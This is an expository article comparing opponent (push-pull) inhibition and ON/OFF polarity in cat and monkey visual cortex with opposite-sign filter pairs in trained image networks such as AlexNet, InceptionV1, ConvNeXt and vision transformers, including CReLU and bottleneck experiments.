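*Opponent Inhibition* (Kayser and Miller, 2002) draws on intracellular recordings in cats by Ferster, by Hirsch and colleagues, and by Anderson and colleagues. In a simple cell's OFF region, a dark stimulus excites the cell and a light stimulus inhibits it. ON regions do the reverse. Physiologists call this arrangement push-pull, or opponent, inhibition. Both kinds of synaptic input come mainly from cells tuned to similar orientations.

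Fibres from the thalamus only excite V1 cells, so the inhibition has to come from inhibitory neurons in the cortex. A neuron that inhibits a simple cell when light falls on the cell's OFF region must itself respond to light there. The same reasoning applies across the whole receptive field, so the inhibition could come from one neuron with roughly the opposite field, or from several neurons with partly overlapping fields that together supply the same pattern of inhibition. If there are several, none of them has to be the exact negative of the simple cell.

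A small calculation shows what the inhibition adds. Suppose cells A and B have opposite polarity and receive only excitation from the thalamus. A's preferred edge excites A strongly and B weakly, while an edge at the wrong orientation excites both moderately. Both cells have a threshold of 3, and doubling the contrast doubles the excitation. Push-pull inhibition subtracts B's excitation from A's before the threshold applies.

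| Stimulus | Excitation of A | Excitation of B | A's output without inhibition | A's output with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred edge, low contrast | 10 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Preferred edge, high contrast | 20 | 4 | 17 | 13 |
| Reversed edge, low contrast | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed edge, high contrast | 4 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong orientation, low contrast | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong orientation, high contrast | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

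Inhibition restricts A's responses to its preferred edge at either contrast; without it, raising the contrast makes A respond to edges at the wrong orientation and even to the reversed edge. Orientation tuning in cat simple cells changes little with contrast, which Kayser and Miller attribute to strong opponent inhibition. In simulations, Teich and Qian (2006, *Comparison among some models of orientation selectivity*) also found that anti-phase inhibition sharpens orientation tuning and strengthens information about phase. These modeling results show that the mechanism would work if the circuit has this form.

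A network unit's negative weights provide the same benefit without input from another unit. In an ordinary first layer, two opposite filters compute their outputs independently unless a designer adds push-pull connections. One network unit therefore performs the combined function of a cortical cell and the inhibitory cells that oppose it.

The argument from rectification applies only if both members of an opposite pair send their outputs onward, but in cortex an inhibitory partner may act only on the cells around it. In that case the pair would help one cell calculate a signed sum but would not preserve the half of that sum that the cell's own threshold removes. Push-pull inhibition is therefore evidence that cat V1 has opposite polarities, but not that it has them for the same reason ReLU networks are thought to.

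### Why a column might hold opposites

Neighbouring cells share an orientation but not a phase, and Kayser and Miller offer an explanation based on how layer 4 might develop. They simulated a column of ten cells, six excitatory and four inhibitory. At the start, each cell receives an unstructured mixture of ON and OFF inputs from the thalamus and has weak connections to all the others.

Excitatory connections then follow a Hebbian rule, strengthening when the cells they connect are active together. An inhibitory connection weakens if the receiving cell is active at the same time, and strengthens if other inhibitory inputs to that cell are active. If cell A inhibits cell B, B is mostly active when A is silent, so B strengthens its response to patterns that don't excite A. The two cells gradually develop opposite receptive fields, and because they now rarely fire together, the inhibition between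 them grows stronger.

An edge and its reversal have the same orientation, so this process aligns the cells' preferred orientations while separating their phases. Across 128 simulations with different starting conditions, excitatory connections mostly linked cells with the same orientation and phase, while inhibitory connections mostly linked cells with the same orientation but opposite phase. Kayser and Miller conclude that cells in a column share the properties that opposite stimuli have in common, whereas the usual view is that a column groups cells with similar preferences.

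The model explains the intracellular findings and the mixture of phases, but each simulated column develops only two absolute phases, 180° apart, whereas DeAngelis and colleagues found phase differences of every size in cats. Scatter in the thalamic inputs gives the simulated cells more varied relative phases but still only two absolute ones. Kayser and Miller suggest that an electrode might pick up cells from adjacent columns, which can differ in absolute phase. The model also relies on a particular pattern of correlated thalamic activity during development, which they present as a prediction.

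DeAngelis and colleagues give a different reason for the variety. A complex cell needs inputs from simple cells with several phases, and if those cells are close together, the connections can be short. This would favour a mixture that includes opposite phases, but any reasonably even set of phases would do. Kittens at four weeks already showed much the same pattern as adult cats, so the mixture is largely in place by then.

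### Dark and light are not equal

The cortex does not treat light and dark alike, as an exact opposite pair would require. V1 neurons respond more strongly on average to dark stimuli than to light ones, perhaps because natural images contain more dark regions. In monkeys, about two thirds of layer 4 neurons and nearly all neurons in layers 2 and 3 respond more strongly to dark stimuli.

The exact negative of a neuron that responds more strongly to dark responds more strongly to light. So if nearly every neuron in a layer favours dark, most of them can't have an exact negative in that layer. Another neuron could still have the opposite arrangement of ON and OFF regions, but with a different balance between them.

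In work from 2021–22, a team at McGill University studied the source of the bias by fitting a small network to recordings from cat V1. The network processes each image in two pathways. The ON pathway blurs the image and keeps the parts that are lighter than average, and the OFF pathway blurs it and keeps the darker parts. Each position in each pathway has a weight at each of seven time steps. A positive weight means that light (in the ON pathway) or dark (in the OFF pathway) at that position raises the neuron's firing rate, and a negative weight means that it lowers the rate. The network then rectifies the weighted sum to produce its output. The team adjusted the weights until this output predicted how the neuron responded to rapid sequences of photographs.

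Of 110 recorded neurons, the team excluded 6 whose receptive fields extended beyond the screen and 30 whose responses the network predicted poorly. Of the 74 that remained, 46 favoured dark and 28 favoured light. A neuron's ON and OFF weights usually had similar shapes and opposite signs, so light tended to lower the firing rate where dark raised it. Push-pull inhibition would produce this pattern.

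Most of the difference between light and dark came from the negative weights. At each neuron's best time step, inhibition by light was about 38 percent stronger than inhibition by dark, while excitation by the two did not differ significantly. This bias seems to come from timing, since inhibition by dark built up more slowly and the bias had disappeared after about 27 milliseconds of the response. In simulations with the fitted networks, light and dark were about equally effective when they covered only regions where they excite the neuron. Dark was more effective when the stimulus also covered part of a region where it inhibits the neuron.

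The weights describe how light changes the firing rate but do not identify the synapses responsible. Light could lower the rate by inhibiting the neuron or by silencing other cells that normally excite it. The McGill results are therefore consistent with the intracellular evidence for push-pull inhibition in cats, but they do not independently confirm the wiring.

Neurons with a strong bias toward light or dark also tended to be less selective for orientation (a correlation of −0.45). *A theory of cortical map formation in the visual brain* (2022) also links the balance of ON and OFF responses in cat cortex to orientation tuning. The most sharply tuned cells, which most resemble a network's edge filters, may therefore be the ones that respond most equally to light and dark. Even these cells are less symmetrical than a network filter, because swapping light and dark in a stimulus can also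 change the timing of a neuron's response.

### Neurons that signal in both directions

Heeger's argument for complementary cells assumes that simple cells have low resting rates. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) recorded 453 V1 neurons in two awake macaques and compared their responses to photographs with their firing rates during a blank grey screen. They found that some neurons were nearly silent except when a few images appeared. Many others had a higher resting rate, and their firing rose above it for some images and fell below it for others.

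The researchers trained a predictive model of each neuron, a "digital twin", and ran it on 1.2 million photographs to find those that should excite or suppress the neuron most. They used the 443 neurons that the models predicted well and looked for suppressing images in those with graded responses. A neuron's most suppressing images resembled one another about as closely as its most exciting images did, so the suppression depended on particular features. In the recordings, the photograph that the model ranked lowest of 75 test photographs usually drove a graded neuron below its resting rate, as predicted. The team found neurons with the same two-way behaviour in mouse V1.

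The images that suppressed the recorded macaque neurons differed from the preferred images in orientation, spatial frequency and texture, not only in polarity. For a simulated simple cell, the least effective images were nearly the preferred image with its polarity reversed, since they had the same orientation and a shifted phase. For a simulated complex cell, the least effective images had nothing in common, so neither simulation explained the recordings.

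For these neurons, firing below the resting rate therefore does not indicate an edge of the opposite polarity, and one neuron cannot simply replace a pair with opposite polarities. However, the features that excited one neuron often suppressed others, so the population does contain opposed preferences, and these cover a wider range of features than polarity.

The comparison with the cat studies has limits. Unlike the macaques, the cats were anaesthetised, which can change resting firing rates. Karantzas and colleagues also did not restrict their analysis to simple cells. They matched the overall contrast of the images but note that some effects of contrast may remain. Their method looks for the image that suppresses a neuron most, so a reversed edge could still suppress a macaque simple cell, as expected from push-pull inhibition, even if another image suppresses it more.

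## What the filters of trained networks show

Physiologists studying cat cortex compared a neuron with whichever neighbour the electrode happened to pick up. Researchers can read all the weights of a trained network, so they can compare each filter with every other filter in its layer and look for its negative.

### The most opposite partner in AlexNet

Shang and colleagues made this comparison in the five convolutional layers of AlexNet. They scaled each filter $f_i$ to length 1 and found the filter $\bar f_i$ in the same layer that has the lowest inner product with it:

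$$\bar f_i = \arg\min_{f_j}\langle f_i, f_j\rangle, \qquad \mu_i = \langle f_i, \bar f_i\rangle$$

The inner product of two filters of length 1 is their cosine similarity, which is also the similarity index that DeAngelis and colleagues calculated for receptive fields. If a filter's similarities to four others are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.9, its partner is the fourth and $\mu$ is −0.9.

A filter's lowest similarity to the others in its layer tends to be negative even when the layer contains no pairs. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 363 weights each (11 by 11 pixels in three colours). Two random filters of that size have a similarity of about 0, give or take 0.05, and the lowest of 95 such values is typically about −0.13. With only nine weights per filter, chance alone would bring the lowest value to about −0.7, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of pairing. Shang and colleagues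 therefore ran the same search on random filters.

In the first layer, the values for AlexNet's filters were far more negative than those for the random filters, which lay just below zero with little spread. The gap shrank with depth. The plotted values reach about −1 in the first layer but only −0.4 or −0.5 in the last three. Shang and colleagues published histograms without averages or a count of pairs, so the results show a clear shift but not the percentage of filters that are paired.

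The decline with depth fits the rectification account, because later layers receive non-negative inputs and have less need for opposite filters. But deeper filters also have many more weights (1,200 each in AlexNet's second layer), so two roughly opposite filters can differ in more ways.

Random filters are a weak baseline for the first layer. Learned filters are smooth and striped, and if several share an orientation, wavelength and position, some will be nearly opposite by chance. Among ten such filters with independent phases, each would typically have a partner within about 18° of its exact opposite, giving a similarity of about −0.95. Among three, the typical gap would be 60° and the similarity about −0.5. AlexNet's first layer has only 96 filters to cover all its orientations, widths and colours, so large matching groups are unlikely, and values near −1 probably reflect a preference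 for opposites. A stricter baseline would keep the learned shapes and shuffle their phases. Comparing each filter with its most similar partner would also help, since independent phases produce near-duplicates as often as near-opposites.

The search finds a partner for every filter, but two filters need not be each other's partners. If three otherwise identical filters have phases of 0°, 170° and 180°, the 0° filter is the partner of both others, but its own partner is the 180° filter. Shang and colleagues allow for this by describing filters as paired with "one or a few others".

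The measure can also miss a pair when a filter's negative is shifted a few pixels to one side within its window, because the shift brings the similarity closer to zero. AlexNet moves its filters across the image four pixels at a time, so a negative shifted by four pixels gives the same output as an aligned one, but at the neighbouring position.

*Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* treats it as fact that trained convolutional filters come in positive and negative pairs. Shang and colleagues' measurement supports this for the early layers of one network from 2012.

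### Adding up a pair in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. In 2020, another group sorted the 1,056 units in its first five layers into families by hand. They found that the first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. They also found that the Gabor filters nearly always come with their negatives, in this network and in other vision models. They judged this by inspection and gave no count, and they studied some units at length but others for only a few minutes. The finding therefore extends the AlexNet result to more networks, but on looser evidence.

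The same researchers described InceptionV1's first-layer filters as messy compared with those of other models. They guessed that the training signal reached the early layers poorly because the network predates techniques that now make deep networks easier to train. Such noise can make a count of filter pairs too low. If two filters would otherwise be exact opposites, but independent noise made up a fifth of each one's squared length, their similarity would be about −0.8 instead of −1. A person would probably still see a pair, but a strict cutoff would reject it.

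Each unit in the second layer takes a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs at a single position, so the connection between two units is one number. Some of these units have positive weights from several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including pairs that are negatives of each other. As a result, they respond to an edge whichever side is light, and they tolerate small shifts in its position.

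A filter for a light bar, with weights (−1, 2, −1), illustrates the arithmetic. Light pixels are 1 and dark pixels are 0. The last column is the sum of the two rectified outputs.

| Pixels | Light side | Bar filter | Its negative | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| light, dark, dark | left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| light, light, dark | left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dark, light, light | right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dark, dark, light | right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

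The bar filter responds to edges of both polarities, but it fails to respond to each polarity at one position, where its negative does respond. An edge filter such as (1, 1, −1, −1) outputs zero for the reversed edge wherever the boundary falls inside its window. InceptionV1 keeps the largest output in each small neighbourhood before its second layer. This makes the response somewhat less sensitive to position, but it can't produce a response to the reversed edge because all the outputs in the neighbourhood are zero.

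This circuit is essentially Hubel and Wiesel's disputed scheme for complex cells, or the energy model without the squaring, except that in InceptionV1 the connections are directly visible in the weights. It also complicates the conjecture by Shang and colleagues that networks learn both filters to keep both signs, because here a later unit discards the sign. Because of rectification, the network needs both filters in either case, and another second-layer unit could keep the sign by subtracting their outputs instead of adding them.

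Both members of the pair excite the next unit in this circuit, unlike the opposed cells in the push-pull inhibition of cat cortex.

### Differences that are visible in the weights

First-layer filters mix colour with brightness. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, point out that the first layer of ZFNet, a close relative of AlexNet, combines edge and colour information. V1 does not fully separate edge and colour information either. Some of its oriented cells oppose one colour to another, as do unoriented cells in small patches of their own. Some physiologists suspect that even the oriented cells that seem insensitive to colour are weakly colour-opponent.

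Exact pairing is more demanding for colour filters because all three colour grids have to change sign together. The negative of a filter for yellow on the left and blue on the right must have blue on the left and yellow on the right. Two filters that look like opposites in a black-and-white picture may therefore not be exact negatives. The visual system has a counterpart to these opposite colour filters at an earlier stage than V1. Harris and colleagues recount that De Valois and colleagues found cells in a monkey's thalamus that red light excites and green light inhibits, and other cells with the reverse response.

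Oriented filters also appear at an earlier stage of processing in networks than in animals. Cells in the retina and thalamus have centre-surround fields, in which a round centre and the ring around it have opposite signs. Most oriented cells come later, in V1. Ordinary convolutional networks usually have oriented filters in the first layer. Harris and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Lindsey and colleagues reported no retina-like centre-surround fields in such networks.

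AlexNet first rectifies its signals in its first layer, whereas in animals rectification happens before V1. The pairs of opposite filters in that layer could therefore correspond either to ON and OFF cells in the retina and thalamus or to simple cells with opposite phases. Only the first match is well established. Because ON and OFF cells come before V1, they don't prove that the network matches V1.

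A convolutional network also has to learn each opposite pair only once, because it applies the same filters across the whole image. AlexNet applies each first-layer filter at 3,025 positions, so learning the negative of one filter creates 3,025 opposite pairs. Cortex has no such copying mechanism and would have to develop each pair separately, in tissue where the balance of ON and OFF responses changes from patch to patch.

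### First layers without a rectifier

AlexNet and InceptionV1 are more than ten years old, and many newer image models do not rectify the output of their first filters directly. Two examples are the standard vision transformer ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. The table compares how many outputs each first layer produces for every number in the image. A filter moves to a new block of pixels at each step, and each pixel holds three numbers.

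| Network | New image values per step | Filters | Outputs per image value | Next operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 | 96 | 2 | ReLU |
| InceptionV1 | 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 | 64 | 5.3 | ReLU |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 | 96 | 2 | layer normalization |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 | 768 | 1 | adding a position code |

AlexNet's first layer has two outputs per image value. Puthawala and colleagues proved that, at this ratio, a layer preserves every input only if its filters form exact opposite pairs. Training doesn't have to produce a layer that preserves every input, but if AlexNet's first layer keeps most of the image, pairs are the efficient way to do it. InceptionV1 has enough units for other arrangements but reportedly has pairs too, so a shortage of units can't fully explain the pairs.

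ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has the same ratio as AlexNet but no rectifier after its first layer, so comparing the two can test whether rectification causes pairing. If it does, ConvNeXt's first filters should form opposite pairs much less than AlexNet's. In ViT-B/16, an opposite pair would waste a filter, because the 768 outputs can preserve the 768 values of a patch only if no filter is a copy or a negative of another.

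No one seems to have published a measurement of pairing for either kind of first layer. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) note in *Unveiling the Unseen* that the first layers of ConvNeXt-style networks learn Gabor-like filters, but left these layers out of their analysis because earlier work had already described such filters.

Research on transformers has mostly asked which patterns the models detect. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines features in every layer of three transformers: a standard ViT, CLIP (trained to match images with captions) and DINOv2 (trained without labels). In the early layers, it reports features for edges, curves and coarse textures, as in convolutional networks, but also features that depend on where in the image a pattern appears. Finding that a model detects edges does not show whether it treats the two polarities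 of an edge separately.

A redesigned transformer shows how a network can work without opposite filters at the input. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström and colleagues (2025) built transformers around the eight rotations and reflections of a square. When the image is mirrored, some features keep their value and others change sign, so a single signed number can represent both an odd pattern and its reverse. Before each nonlinearity, the network converts the features into sums and differences. If the unchanging part is zero and the sign-changing part is $s$, these are $s$ and $-s$, up to scale. The opposite pair therefore appears just before the nonlinearity and disappears after it. The researchers built this step in, so the result shows that the scheme works but not that an ordinary transformer learns it.

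The nonlinearity in these transformers and in ConvNeXt is GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. It multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal random number is below $x$. GELU turns 3 into 2.996 and −3 into −0.004, and it gives −0.5 and −1.05 nearly the same output, −0.154. Negative responses are therefore small and ambiguous, but a pair still carries everything, because

$$x = \mathrm{GELU}(x) - \mathrm{GELU}(-x)$$

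holds exactly for every $x$. The argument for pairs should therefore apply to any network that puts a GELU straight after its first filters. No pairing measurement for such a network has come to light.

### Networks trained without labels

The training task affects the first layer too. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained an AlexNet on unlabelled photographs by grouping the images and then having the network predict the groups. Most of the network's first-layer filters captured only colour. When the photographs first went through a Sobel filter, a fixed operation that measures how steeply brightness changes, the first layer learned edge detectors. An AlexNet can therefore rectify its outputs and still learn few filters of the kind that Shang and colleagues found in opposite pairs. No published study appears to report whether these colour filters, or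 the filters in other self-supervised first layers, have opposites.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports that some directions learned from deeper layers of DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, are almost exact negatives of each other. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, which describes the network's activity as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to interpret each direction as a concept. One opposite pair is interpreted as white shirts and black shirts, which resembles a reversal of polarity. Another is interpreted as vertical and horizontal lines, but reversing polarity does not turn a vertical line into a horizontal one.

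These pairs may result partly from the use of a sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders normally allow only non-negative coefficients, so, like non-negative sparse coding, they need separate entries for a direction and its negative. Even if DINOv2 stored white and black shirts as opposite ends of one axis, the autoencoder would still separate them into two concepts.

### On and off filters in depthwise layers

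The largest surveys of filters in newer networks cover depthwise convolutions. A depthwise filter processes a single channel of its input, rather than all of them like an ordinary filter, and a separate "pointwise" step then mixes the channels. Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million depthwise filters for each of two sizes and trained an autoencoder to compress each filter to one number. Filters with similar numbers had similar shapes, and ten patterns covered most of them. Of the networks' filters, 97 percent of the 6,624 in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny were close enough to one of these patterns to be classified, compared with 57 percent in ConvMixer.

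Filters with a positive centre and a negative surround are among the most common in ConvNeXt V2, and so are filters with the opposite signs. Crosses and first derivatives, which resemble small edge detectors, also occur with both signs. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues argue that such filters stay general even in deep layers, where most researchers had expected specialised ones.

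These shares, like Hubel and Wiesel's counts of ON-centre and OFF-centre bar fields, describe a population and do not show that its members form opposite pairs. Each depthwise filter in ConvNeXt has its own input channel. If one channel carries redness and another carries texture, a positive-centre filter on the first and a negative-centre filter on the second do not produce opposite outputs, even though their weights are opposite. Testing for functional pairs would require comparing the inputs as well as the filters.

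The sign of a depthwise filter may not matter much. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) describes a ConvNeXt block as applying the depthwise filter, then layer normalization, then a pointwise step, and then the GELU. The pointwise step can reverse the sign of any filter's output before the GELU by giving it a negative weight.

*The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) supports this with an experiment that approximates every depthwise filter as $a f + b$, where $f$ is one of eight fixed shapes. A negative $a$ flips the sign of the shape, so a filter and its opposite count as the same one. When all its depthwise filters were replaced this way without further training, ConvNeXt V2 Tiny fell from 83.0 to 76.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. With eight random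 shapes, it fell to 0.1 percent.

They then trained the network from scratch with the eight shapes frozen, leaving out $a$ because the pointwise weights can take over its role. The set includes one centre-surround filter and one smooth derivative along each axis, but not the negatives of these three. Accuracy reached 82.7 percent, compared with 82.5 percent for the same network with freely trained filters. The negatives were evidently unnecessary, as the rectification account predicts for filters whose signed outputs go straight into a weighted sum.

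That account still predicts opposite pairs, but later in the block. Each GELU receives a weighted sum of many depthwise outputs and reduces it to nearly zero when it is negative. A search for opposite pairs in ConvNeXt should therefore compare the combined weights that feed each GELU, not the depthwise filters alone.

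## What happens when the network or its training is changed

AlexNet and ConvNeXt differ in many ways besides the rectifier, so comparing their learned filters can't show whether rectification causes pairing. A better test is to replace the rectifier, retrain the network and look at the filters again.

### Giving every filter a built-in negative

Shang and colleagues came close to this test with CReLU, which passes on both the positive and negative parts of each filter's response and so makes it redundant to learn the filter's negative as well. They replaced the ReLU with CReLU in the first four layers of All-CNN-B, a classifier laid out much like AlexNet, and trained it on ImageNet. When they searched again for each filter's most opposite partner, the trained filters looked no more paired than random ones in any of the four layers. The plotted first-layer similarities run from about −0.3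 to −0.05, whereas AlexNet's reached about −1.

The rectification account predicts this, but the two networks also differ in other ways. The paired filters came from AlexNet and the unpaired ones from All-CNN-B, which lacks AlexNet's max-pooling, normalization and large final layers. None of these differences is an obvious reason for pairs to vanish, so rectification remains the best explanation. Finding pairs in All-CNN-B with its original ReLU would make the case much stronger.

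The share of ImageNet images that the network mislabelled fell from 41.81 to 39.82 percent. Some of that gain could come from size, since the CReLU version has 10.1 million weights and the original has 9.4 million. Experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories, test this possibility by varying the number of filters in another network. The errors below are averages over ten trained networks.

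| Operation | Filters per layer | Outputs per layer | Weights | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | standard | standard | 1.4M | 10.20% | 38.52% |
| ReLU | double | double | 5.6M | 9.87% | 36.73% |
| CReLU | standard | double | 2.8M | 9.39% | 33.76% |
| CReLU | half | standard | 0.7M | 9.44% | 36.20% |
| Absolute value | standard | standard | 1.4M | 10.26% | 37.24% |

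With half the filters, the CReLU network made fewer errors than a ReLU network with eight times as many weights. That makes sense if ReLU networks use some of their filters to represent the negatives of others. But CReLU networks also overfitted less, which may account for part of the advantage. On ImageNet, using CReLU in seven or nine layers instead of four did not improve results further, which is consistent with pairing becoming less common in AlexNet's deeper layers.

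### Do later layers use the sign?

It is easy to check what the next layer of a CReLU network does with polarity, because each unit in that layer has separate weights for the positive and negative parts of a filter's response. If the two weights were equal in every unit, the layer would discard the polarity, and the two sets of weights would have a correlation of 1 across units. If they were opposite, the layer would recover the signed response, and the correlation would be −1.

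In a version with CReLU in seven layers, the average correlation for the two polarities of a first-layer filter was 0.37, compared with 0.17 for outputs of unrelated filters. Later layers therefore treated the two polarities somewhat alike, but far from identically. The spread was as large as the average, so some filters may have fed into units that respond almost equally to both polarities, while others did not. The averages for unrelated outputs were positive in every layer, which could mean that Shang and colleagues averaged absolute values. In that case, some of the first-layer correlations may be negative.

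A network may use polarity without needing it. When Shang and colleagues used the absolute value instead of CReLU in the first four layers, the ImageNet error was 41.12 percent, slightly lower than with ReLU. Without biases, such a layer gives the same outputs for an image and its photographic negative, but it can still preserve whether two neighbouring edges have the same polarity. If one filter measures $p$, another measures $q$ and a third measures $p+q$, then $|p+q|$ equals $|p|+|q|$ only when $p$ and $q$ don't have opposite signs. A classifier could therefore lose the overall polarity of a photograph and keep nearly everything else. Shang and colleagues reported no pairing measurements for the absolute-value networks, so the prediction that they too lack pairs remains untested.

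The experiment supports the claim that a system tends to develop opposite filters if it rectifies, has few units and learns by reducing its errors. V1 rectifies, but it isn't short of cells, and nobody knows whether it learns in a comparable way. Kayser and Miller's simulated column also developed opposite fields, through inhibition between cells and with no pressure to preserve information. If V1 has an excess of opposite pairs, the CReLU result can't show which process produced it.

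### A bottleneck like the optic nerve

Ordinary networks learn oriented filters in their first layer, whereas the visual system has round centre-surround fields before oriented ones. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) suspected that this difference was due to the optic nerve, which carries everything the eye sees through relatively few fibres. They trained networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, using two layers to represent the retina and the layers after them to represent the brain's visual areas. They varied the number of channels at the retina's output.

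When the retinal output layer had 32 channels, like the other layers, most of its receptive fields were oriented. Reducing it to four, two or one channels made its fields centre-surround, and oriented fields appeared in the next layer. A second narrow layer, representing the thalamus, also developed centre-surround fields, and oriented fields then appeared one layer later. The order of processing now resembled that of the visual system, although the networks had learned only to label pictures.

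The networks also learned retinal units of opposite polarities. In most of the networks, a channel used the same weights everywhere. In one version, every retinal unit could learn its own weights, but the units still fell into two clusters, one with ON centres and one with OFF centres. Oriented units in the convolutional networks got their input mainly from centre-surround units lined up along their preferred edge, with positive weights where the polarities agreed and negative weights where they conflicted. Heeger, Simoncelli and Movshon had built the same arrangement into their model by hand.

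Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the units after the bottleneck resembled simple or complex cells. They started from several random images and altered each to increase a unit's response. A simple cell should lead to the same preferred image every time, and a complex cell to different ones. By this test, most units in the first layer after the bottleneck were simple and most in the next layer were complex. The test doesn't isolate polarity, because a unit's preferred images may differ in position or shape instead. The bottleneck makes the network's sequence of receptive fields more like the visual system's, but the team didn't measure opposite pairs among the oriented units, so the study doesn't show whether the network's "V1" is paired like AlexNet's first layer.

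A network whose bottleneck has a single channel can't have separate ON and OFF channels, but if that channel has a positive bias, it can signal both light and dark, like Heeger's neuron with a high resting rate. Harris and colleagues found something consistent with this in a colour version of the experiment. They classified units in 2,490 trained models, calling a unit opponent if some stimuli raise its output above a baseline and others lower it. Almost all the units in a narrow bottleneck were opponent for both space and colour. Such a unit can carry both signs in one channel instead of the two that a rectified pair needs, which is useful when channels are scarce.

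The units in the following layer became non-opponent, but this may be consistent with the oriented fields that Lindsey and colleagues saw there. If the classification uses a unit's output after rectification, an edge detector that outputs zero for a blank image can't go any lower, so it would count as non-opponent whatever the signs of its weights. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) had already found both kinds of opponency in a network with a retinal bottleneck.

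A more serious dispute concerns the cause of the centre-surround fields. During ordinary training, error signals travel backwards from the output through the same connections that carry the image forwards. A narrow layer therefore restricts both the information that reaches later layers and the error signal that reaches earlier ones. *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback* (2025) separated these two effects by using a training method with its own feedback connections. Restricting only the feedback was enough to produce centre-surround fields in the retinal layer. When the forward bottleneck remained but the feedback was unrestricted, the retinal fields became orientation-selective. On this evidence, the shape of early filters depends on how a network learns as well as on its anatomy, and the resemblance to the retina may not come from the optic nerve's limited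 capacity.

The number of layers also affects the first-layer filters. Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, trained small colour networks of two to five layers on CIFAR-10. In the two-layer networks, first-layer filters responded strongly to fewer images than in the deeper networks, and favoured particular object categories more. The images, training procedure and first-layer size were the same throughout, so natural images alone don't determine the first-layer filters. Slapik didn't measure polarity, and with only six filters in the first layer, opposite-polarity pairs would leave room for just three different patterns.

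### A single filter before the first layer

A milder change is to put one extra filter in front of an otherwise ordinary network. In *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) added an 11-by-11-pixel filter, followed by a ReLU and a normalization step, and let training on greyscale CIFAR-10 set its weights. The filter became round, with a centre and surround of opposite sign, and had a correlation of about 0.94 with the standard mathematical description of a thalamic cell's receptive field.

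The extra filter also changed the 64 filters of the next layer. Without it, the layer contained both oriented filters and round blobs. Adding it removed the blobs and left sharply oriented filters, along with some irregular shapes that fitted neither type. Bertoni and colleagues then analysed the 48 filters that most resembled Gabor functions, which had an average correlation of about 0.93 with the fitted functions. The claim that only oriented filters remain therefore needs qualifying, because this detailed comparison left out a quarter of the layer.

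They later added sideways connections between the filters, like those within V1, but trained these connections only after the filters had finished learning, so they can't have caused the sharper orientation tuning.

The fitted functions also show the filters' polarity. Bertoni and colleagues sorted the 48 filters into odd and even. They arranged the odd ones over a full 360° of direction, because a light-left and a dark-left filter share an orientation but point opposite ways. The directions covered the circle fairly evenly. Some of the even filters had dark centres, and the team flipped their signs before displaying them. Both groups therefore contained both polarities, as in Hubel and Wiesel's counts, but the team did not look for filters that were each other's negatives. Such pairs would be simple to count using the fitted position, wavelength and phase of every filter.

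The extra filter is a limited model of the thalamus because it supplies only one rectified channel, whereas V1 receives both ON and OFF signals. Later layers can't recover what the ReLU removes from that channel, even if they contain pairs of opposite filters.

### Training on blurred images

If the training images change but the architecture stays the same, any difference in tuning must come from the images. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, argued that standard training images are unrealistically sharp. Human vision is blurry away from the centre of gaze, and nearby objects go out of focus when the eyes fixate on something distant. They trained eight network architectures on clear images only, on mostly clear images with some blur, or on an equal mixture of five blur levels from none to severe.

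Researchers trained networks on clear, slightly blurred or strongly blurred images, then showed them striped gratings, as physiologists do with V1 cells. Networks trained on blurrier images preferred coarser stripes. Most networks trained on blurred images also responded to a wider range of stripe widths, especially in their middle layers.

Training networks on strongly blurred images improved their predictions of recorded responses in macaque V1 on two separate datasets, while weak blur clearly helped on only one. The monkeys in the first dataset had seen clear images, so the benefit did not depend on testing with blur. In human brain scans, predictions for early visual areas improved for clear pictures and for pictures reduced to fine detail, but not for blurred ones. Jang and Tong attributed the fine-detail result to a difference between brains and standard networks: human early visual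 areas responded in much the same way to different objects shown in fine detail, whereas the networks told them apart too well.

A filter's preferred stripe width depends partly on the photographs researchers choose for training. Two networks with the same architecture and the same rectifier can match V1 to different degrees, so a poor match doesn't necessarily count against the architecture. Blur shouldn't affect pairing much, because a blurred light–dark edge is still a light–dark edge, but Jang and Tong did not test this.

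### Building in ON and OFF channels

Some researchers copy parts of the visual system into a network and leave the rest to training. In *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021) added two fixed filters, one with an ON centre and the other its negative. They split two early layers into parallel branches, each with half the filters, and added the ON response to one branch and the OFF response to the other. This design kept the number of trained weights the same.

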